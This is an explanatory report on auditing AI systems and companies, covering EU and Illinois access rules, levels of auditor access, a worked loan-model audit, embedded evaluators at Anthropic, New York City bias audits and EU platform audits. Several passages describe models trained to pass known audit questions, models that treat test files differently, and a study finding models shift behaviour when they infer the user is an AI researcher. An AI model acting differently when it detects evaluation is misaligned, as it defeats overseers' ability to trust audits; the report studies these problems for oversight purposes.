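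Neither bill appears to have become law. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, though members can reintroduce it. The proposals to override state AI laws may matter more to auditors in the short run. If Congress passed a three-year suspension early in 2027, like the one in June's House draft, and it covered SB 315, it would still be in force when the Illinois audits are due to start.

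### Who may see what

The table combines the EU rules, once they fully apply, with those of Illinois from 2028. "By contract" means that the company decides.

| | High-risk system in the EU | General-purpose model in the EU | Large frontier developer in Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Database entry, for most listed uses | Summary of training content | Safety framework, transparency reports, redacted audit report |
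| Deployers | Instructions for use; logs under their control | By contract | Same as the public, or more by contract |
| Private auditors | By contract. Notified bodies: documentation and datasets, with the trained model as a last resort | By contract, unless the Commission appoints them | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, unredacted |
| National or state authorities | Documentation, logs and datasets, with source code as a last resort | Technical documentation, on request | Redacted audit report, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
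| AI Office | Similar powers to national authorities, for the systems it supervises | Documentation, further information and access to the model, including source code | Nothing |

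## How can an auditor check a company's disclosures and explanations?

An auditor with access to documents, data and the model still has to work out which of the company's statements can be tested with them. A statement about a single case is usually easy to test. If the bank wrote in its letter that debts of €4,000 would have led to approval, the auditor can enter that figure and check the result. Statements about every case are much harder to test, because no practical number of trials can confirm them. Even if each of the scoring model's 20 inputs had only ten possible values, there would be 10²⁰ combinations, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take about three million years.

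### What each level of access allows

Software testers have long distinguished black-box access, where they see only what a program returns, from white-box access to its inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to AI, with degrees of partial, or "grey-box", access in between. It also adds "outside-the-box" access to records of how a company built and used the system. The table applies this scheme to the kinds of claim companies make.

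| What the auditor gets | Claims about ability that the auditor can check | Explanations that the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Accuracy on cases the auditor chooses | "With debts of €4,000, we would have approved the loan" |
| Output probabilities | Calibration, if the true results are known | "Your debts raised the estimate most" |
| Weights and activations | Resistance to rare inputs that ordinary tests miss | "Any debt below €4,000 would also have worked", if the model is simple enough to read |
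| Ability to modify the model | "We removed this dangerous ability" | "This part of the model caused the answer" |
| Records and staff | "We published all our test results" | "Our officer also read your pay slips" |

An auditor can learn a good deal from a system's outputs alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, in which the auditor submits inputs and observes the outputs, because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system and how it would behave in practice. This method also works for any kind of model.

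Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who see only outputs will find only the failures their questions trigger. A company that knows the questions can also train the model to pass without fixing the fault. During the drafting of the AI Act, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as examining inputs and outputs. This argument is somewhat persuasive for source code, but much less so for the model's weights.

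The bank's estimated probabilities of default show how close each decision was. The bank refuses everyone above 8%, so it refuses both an applicant at 8.1% and one at 40%, and an auditor who sees only the refusals can't tell them apart. With the estimates and the repayment records, the auditor can also test whether about 5% of borrowers rated at 5% defaulted. This test works only for people who got a loan, since nobody knows whether the others would have repaid.

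Auditors with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes while it runs) can search systematically for inputs that make it fail, and can look for evidence that a failure won't occur. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to a user's politics. Test conversations can reveal cases where it does. But if a classifier trained on the model's activations can't predict whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence that the chatbot won't tailor its answers. It isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

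Auditors most need to be able to modify a model when a company claims to have removed one of its abilities. Safety training often only teaches a model to refuse, and Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a little further training on harmful examples undid almost all of its effect. An auditor who can't retrain the model may therefore mistake a refusal for an inability.

Even an auditor with full access to the model needs access to the company's records and people. The weights don't show where the training data came from, or whether the company ran ten tests and published the best three. When the evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, it used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

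*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides checks of the Act's requirements into tests and controls. A test measures behaviour, such as whether a system's confidence matches its accuracy. A control concerns the organisation and its safeguards, such as whether a person can override the system, or whether its logs would reveal tampering.

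### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how much the auditor took on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of the leading developers.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries, output probabilities, versions without safety filters, some documents and interviews | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
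| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs and training data, interviews across departments | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models and training data, with continuous monitoring | Compromised monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams as well | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

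The levels differ in what an auditor can honestly conclude. In the paper's examples, an AAL-1 auditor reports that it "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability in three weeks, while an AAL-2 auditor reports that it reproduced the company's tests. The first statement would be true even if the auditor had hardly looked, so it means little without a description of the search.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments soon. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in demand for audits but are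 also well placed to know what auditors currently don't get to see.

They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes significantly. The vendor in our example refits its scoring model every January, so an audit from November could be out of date within two months.

### An audit of the loan model's explanations

Checking a small scoring model is a much smaller job. Suppose that the bank refused 6,000 personal loans last year and gave each applicant a counterfactual explanation, and that a regulator asks an auditor whether these explanations were true.

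The auditor first has to confirm that the model being examined is the one that made the decisions. If the bank runs its own copy, the auditor can compute the file's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the vendor's copy. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the auditor can rerun old applications and check that the estimates match the logged ones to the last decimal. The vendor could have forged the logs, so the auditor should also compare some results with the letters that applicants received. Brundage and colleagues include a check that the audited model is the deployed one only at AAL-2 and above, so a lower-level audit might examine the wrong model.

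Next, the auditor draws refusals at random from the full list. The bank must not choose them, and they should be real decisions, since a model built to deceive auditors can treat artificial files differently. The logs must also be complete enough to rerun each case.

The auditor then recomputes each explanation with the same software and settings. For SHAP values, this requires the same comparison group of people, which the auditor can get only from the vendor's records. Estimated SHAP values also vary a little from run to run, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error. A match shows that the company used the method it claims, but not that the method explains the model well.

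The most important step is to apply the recommended change and run the model again. For our applicant, the auditor changes the debts from €9,000 to €4,000 and leaves the other 19 facts alone. According to the letter, the estimate should then be 7%. If the model returns 8.3%, the applicant would still have been above the limit and the explanation was false. Because the changed file is partly artificial, the auditor should also look for real applicants with nearly the same facts and check that the bank treated them the same way.

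The auditor doesn't have to repeat this for all 6,000 refusals. If a share p of the explanations is false, the chance of finding at least one false explanation among n random cases is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of cases contain an error (p = 0.02), a random sample of 149 cases (n = 149) has a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 95%, of including at least one. The number of cases needed for the same probability rises quickly as errors become rarer.

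| Share of false explanations | Random cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If all 149 explanations are true, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of the bank's explanations were false, which could still mean that nearly 120 applicants received a false one.

A random sample can also miss a problem that affects a small group. Suppose recent migrants make up 5% of refused applicants and a fifth of the explanations they receive are false, while everyone else's are true. Only 1% of all explanations are false, so a random sample of 149 cases has about a 78% chance of including a false one. If the auditor samples only recent migrants, 14 cases are enough for a 95% chance. An auditor who suspects such a problem should sample that group separately.

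Even a perfect result would not have helped our applicant. The explanation described the model correctly, since the model would have recommended approval at €4,000. But the debt figure was wrong, and it was wrong in the credit register too. To discover the error, the auditor would have had to ask the applicant or the lender who received the missing €5,000.

The auditor needs different evidence to check the bank's account of what its officers did. If the bank states in its letters that an officer weighed each score against the pay slips, but the logs show that officers followed 998 of 1,000 recommendations and spent 40 seconds on each, the auditor has good reason to interview the officers.

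### When the model recognises the auditor

The scoring model can't detect that an auditor is testing it, because it receives only 20 facts about a borrower. But a chatbot or agent may receive its user's name and email address. *user awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the non-profit lab Transluce, reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who they infer the user is.

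The researchers gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities. When the user was identified as a well-known person in AI, the models were on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that they would act as they had said, and 1.5 points less confident that they could solve hard problems. They also graded other answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. Shifts for some individuals were several times as large. A smaller comparison of 24 models from six families found shifts mostly in the same direction.

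Shifts of one or two points wouldn't overturn most audit findings. A greater worry is that fewer than 1% of the reasoning records in the main experiment mentioned the user's identity, so auditors can't rely on a model's reasoning to reveal these shifts. They can reduce the problem by using accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, also wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it hasn't detected an audit. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, replies that random samples of past use don't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples of ordinary use, to measure how often known problems occur, and designed tests, which can reveal problems that haven't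 happened yet.

### Checking a model without exposing it

Companies often refuse to give auditors deep access because an auditor might leak the model. Limiting the auditor to queries doesn't always prevent this. If the loan model were a simple scorecard that added 20 weighted inputs to a starting value and returned the raw score, 21 well-chosen queries would reveal the starting value and every weight. The vendor would then have to rely on the auditor's duty of confidentiality.

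For larger models, Casper and colleagues describe safeguards such as remote access, in which auditors send their analyses to the company's servers and receive the results but can't copy the weights. Auditors might first develop the analyses on a mock model and mock data. Remote access needs careful design because some harmless-looking results, such as weights multiplied by activations, may let someone reconstruct the weights.

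The company can also let auditors work with the full model in a secure room on its premises. This is expensive, but it has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Brundage and colleagues cite another precedent, the "clean teams" used in mergers, whose members see confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

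An auditor can test a company's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read. The company loads its model and the auditor loads the test questions, and neither can copy the other's material. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this on NVIDIA H100 chips with software from OpenMined, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The trial therefore doesn't show that the method works for a full-size model. An enclave also doesn't by itself establish that the model inside is the one customers use, and both sides have to trust the chip's maker.

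Cryptography can supply that missing link. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that a given response came from it. The commitment works like the file fingerprint in the loan audit. The proof is a zkSNARK, a short piece of data showing that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, in this case the model's weights. A customer could use the proof to check whether a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model.

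The drawback is that proofs are expensive, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. (MoE, or mixture-of-experts, models use only part of their network for each word.) At the top of that range, an answer that normally costs one cent to produce would cost nearly a dollar. An auditor could limit the expense by demanding proofs for only a random sample of answers, but the company mustn't know in advance which ones the auditor will pick. Proofs for 149 answers would cost about as much as 14,000 ordinary answers, a small expense for a chatbot that gives a million a month.

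FlashProve proves where an answer came from, but not that the answer is true or the model safe. It covers outputs rather than explanations, but two such proofs could in principle establish a counterfactual, with one showing that the committed model refused the original file and the other that it approved the changed one. A scoring model is much smaller than a language model, so the computation might be manageable. SHAP would be much harder to prove, because an exact calculation runs the model many more times. A proof of the calculation also wouldn't show that the applicant really owed €9,000.

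### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A technically perfect audit is worth little if the auditor is afraid to report what it finds. Contracts can stop a fee from depending on the result, but Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access. They cite recurring problems in other industries where companies choose their own auditors. They recommend:

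- no direct shareholding by the lead auditor in the audited company;
- no heavy dependence on one client (other professions often draw the line at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees);
- waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies;
- public disclosure of conflicts of interest;
- new ways of paying for audits, with progress by the end of 2026.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the 10% limit would be hard to meet in a field with so few frontier developers, and suggest that a higher limit may be necessary. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

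### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI developer to host a team of outside evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks, and committed Anthropic to the proposal immediately.

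Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Dario Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators who work among the staff are more likely to learn what the company left out.

Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, raised two main objections in Krywko's article. The first is that evaluators who have a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks become friends with the people they are supposed to criticise, which Edwards calls "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." The second concerns redaction, because Amodei reserved the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though not findings that are merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving this right from the start defeats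 the purpose, and Edwards expects commercial and political interests to determine what the company removes.

Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents are as useless to them as none. This creates a tension, because auditors can't question staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating the auditors or having colleagues who never visit the company review their reports might help, but both make the work slower and more expensive.

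Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work on these terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, and quotes Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, cautioning that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data or model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it considers the redactions justified.

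METR's first results from work inside Anthropic give both sides some support. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

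Access to Anthropic's private analysis revealed a discrepancy that no outside test could have. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and it described a figure above two as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the company's own analysis supported.

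The evaluators also disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An earlier review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. These disagreements are some evidence that the company had not captured its evaluators, although eleven weeks is a short time for capture to develop.

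The objection to redaction has proved more justified. METR disclosed in its assessment that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but in a report about how fast a company does research, it could justify redacting almost any important fact. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from this assessment, far more than the categories in the October announcement would allow. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know how much they are taking on trust.

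Evaluators differ in how they are paid. METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of its models. It can afford this because it has donor support that few auditors have. METR said in an August update that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's main business includes helping clients deploy AI, so it may want to stay on good terms with Anthropic, a leading supplier. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence, but it concedes in the announcement that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see or how they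 should report.

Under the present arrangement, Anthropic can't stop METR from publishing a critical report, but nothing in the announced terms obliges it to invite METR back. Legislation could partly address this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law. Such a law could let a regulator assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

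## What happened where audits and notices were already required?

Illinois won't require audits of AI developers until 2028, but two older laws already have a track record. New York City employers have had to publish bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's largest online platforms published their first compulsory audits in late 2024.

### How New York's bias audit works

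The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing it.

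The auditor calculates ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. Some groups are tiny. In an example in the city's rules, 17 Native American or Alaska Native women apply and seven advance, giving them a ratio of 0.79, the only one below 0.8. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, including this one, but the summary must still give the group's size and selection rate.

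If a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. This comparison can miss a large gap in who gets interviewed. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and five women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33.

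The employer must post a summary of the audit on the jobs section of its website before using the tool. At least ten business days in advance, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool assesses. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require the employer to offer one. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

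### 391 employers and 18 audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for these documents about four months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the findings and emailed the employers to ask about any documents the search had missed.

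| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without such openings | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These 95% of employers may not all have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. For example, an employer that gives a software score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each needs an audit. If it used the same software but gave the interview 40% and the score 30%, it wouldn't need one. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

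An employer may also lawfully post no notice because it uses no such tool, or because it emails the notice only to people who apply, which the students didn't do. Or it may be breaking the law, for example by keeping a bad audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that complied but not those that broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. It's unclear whether that helped applicants, since nobody has to publish the bias of human reviewers.

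Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But employers choose what to publish, and auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a poor ratio could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost far more than the city's fines. Because employers can withhold poor results, the published ratios can't show whether the law has reduced discrimination.

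### What a larger set of audits left out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result of nine low ratios out of 386 than it looks, because one audit can contain 23 ratios. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being low, as the earlier result implies, about 42% of audits with 23 ratios would contain at least one low ratio.

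Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Suppose that 25 more people had applied in the first example without stating their sex. If all 25 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 125, or 32%, and their ratio would be 0.64. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.04. Where audits disclosed how many people were missing, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing people were split among the groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

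Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring. The rules allow test data when real data are too scarce, and in some audits the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so these audits could hardly have found bias. Employers may also post an audit that pools several companies' data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from that employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* attributes part of the problem to the rules, which leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

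### The city's enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was advised to complain to the employer. (They write for DCI, a consultancy that sells these bias audits.)

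The department had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers with published audits, so the comparison didn't cover employers that had posted nothing.

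The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This isn't very reassuring, because it had missed most of the potential violations in the material it reviewed. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it refused to investigate why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had written that the law doesn't let the department investigate proactively, but the Comptroller thought the law allowed proactive enforcement. The Comptroller's reading seems better, since the law lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct violations and doesn't mention complaints.

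Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Samuel Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Levine emphasised enforcing existing laws in a recent speech on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). But no fine for a missing bias audit appears to be public yet.

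### Audits of Europe's largest platforms

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU as "very large" and publishes the list. The company behind each one must hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, traces the demand for such checks to doubts about the figures platforms report about themselves.

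The auditors check compliance with the DSA's duties, such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing "systemic risks" to society. Solarova and Pecher (2026) single out three duties that concern algorithms: limits on profiling minors, transparency about how recommender systems choose content, and limits on using sensitive data to target ads.

Most of the audits had negative results. Gjorgjiev (2026) reports that in 2024, the audits of 19 platforms and search engines all except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions. In 2025, 19 of 23 received negative opinions. But in Compact's *From regulation to reality*, the first-year count of 18 negative results includes qualified opinions, in which an auditor finds a company compliant except on specified points. A platform with a few failures can therefore get the same label as one that fails broadly. The lower share of negative opinions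 in 2025 could reflect better compliance, the newly added platforms or more lenient auditors.

Sometimes auditors gave no opinion. The accounting firm KPMG compared the reports and counted two overall "disclaimers of opinion". It also found disclaimers on individual duties for every platform that the Commission was investigating, so the audits were least informative about some of these platforms.

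Auditors can still reach conclusions while an investigation is open. FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave unfavourable findings on duties that the Commission was still investigating. X then hired BDO instead, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). The change doesn't show that BDO is more lenient, but other auditors could reasonably conclude that a critical report might lose them a client.

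Critics also object to the audit criteria. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) found that platforms had defined some of the benchmarks for their own compliance. For example, the DSA requires platforms to process reports of illegal content in a timely manner. If a platform sets its own limit at seven days, an auditor can confirm that it met the limit in 98% of cases without considering whether seven days is timely. The paper also found that auditors were reluctant to interpret the law or to assess systemic risks in depth, especially those from recommender systems.

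### Researchers' access to platform data

The DSA also lets outsiders examine platforms without being hired by them. Researchers can apply to a national authority for vetting and then request non-public data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025, so there is little evidence yet of how well this process works. Platforms must also give qualifying researchers access to data that is already public.

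On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first decision that a company had breached the DSA. The fine covered X's obstruction of researchers' access to public data, its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. Pingen explains in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X's terms banned researchers from collecting public data independently, for example by scraping, and that its official access procedure added further obstacles. X had 90 working days to fix the archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

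The decision came two years after the Commission opened its investigation, according to PBS News' *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025). A researcher who needed the data for the European elections of June 2024 would have waited until 18 months after the vote just for the decision.

### Who decides, who pays and who reads

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies? | The employer, in private | The Commission, in public |
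| Who sets the criteria? | The city sets the formula; employers, vendors and auditors choose much of the data | The law and the Commission; platforms define some benchmarks |
| Who pays the auditor? | Normally the employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Who reads the result? | Meant for candidates, but mostly researchers | The Commission, national authorities and researchers |
| What must follow a bad result? | Nothing under this law | The platform must act on the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so |

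Few job candidates are likely to read New York's audits. The Cornell students clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages and often found nothing, and Wright and colleagues judged that none of the 13 different reports explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. The DSA's reports at least go to authorities that can act on them.

### Lessons for audits of AI developers

The rule on who decides whether a company is covered probably matters most. Because the Commission publishes its list, Gjorgjiev could see that Temu and XNXX were missing from the second round of reports. In New York, nobody can tell what the 373 missing audits mean. Illinois is closer to the EU because its thresholds cover a few well-known companies, but outsiders often can't tell how much computing power a company near the threshold has used. For high-risk systems, the AI Act partly avoids New York's problem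 by requiring companies to register products they have decided are exempt.

Illinois also has the problem of self-written benchmarks, because the main standard there is the developer's own safety framework. The platform audits suggest that few auditors will question whether such a standard is demanding enough. A developer could also replace a critical auditor, as X did. A law could make this harder by fixing the auditor's term at several years or requiring the company to explain publicly why it changed auditors.

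Regulators should also recheck some of the audits. In New York, a second review of 32 companies found at least 16 more potential problems than the first, so even a small sample can reveal a lot about the quality of the audits and the regulator.

The impact ratio is much harder to apply to general-purpose models. A hiring tool makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, so a table of past results can describe an important part of what it does. A table can't do this for a general-purpose model, and there are hardly any past cases of the catastrophes that Illinois is concerned about. Auditors of AI developers will have to rely more on judgment, as platform auditors do when they assess systemic risks. Critics found this the weakest part of the platform audits.

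Employers tend to withhold bad audits, but AI developers may be less likely to do so. Although developers have similar reasons to fear lawsuits, so few companies are covered that people would notice a missing report. A developer is more likely to redact bad findings from a report it publishes.

Rules that give researchers access to platform data carry over only partly to AI systems. Much of what researchers study on platforms is public, but chatbot conversations are private, so a similar right to AI usage data would need stronger privacy protection. However, outsiders can test some of a developer's claims by querying a publicly available model.
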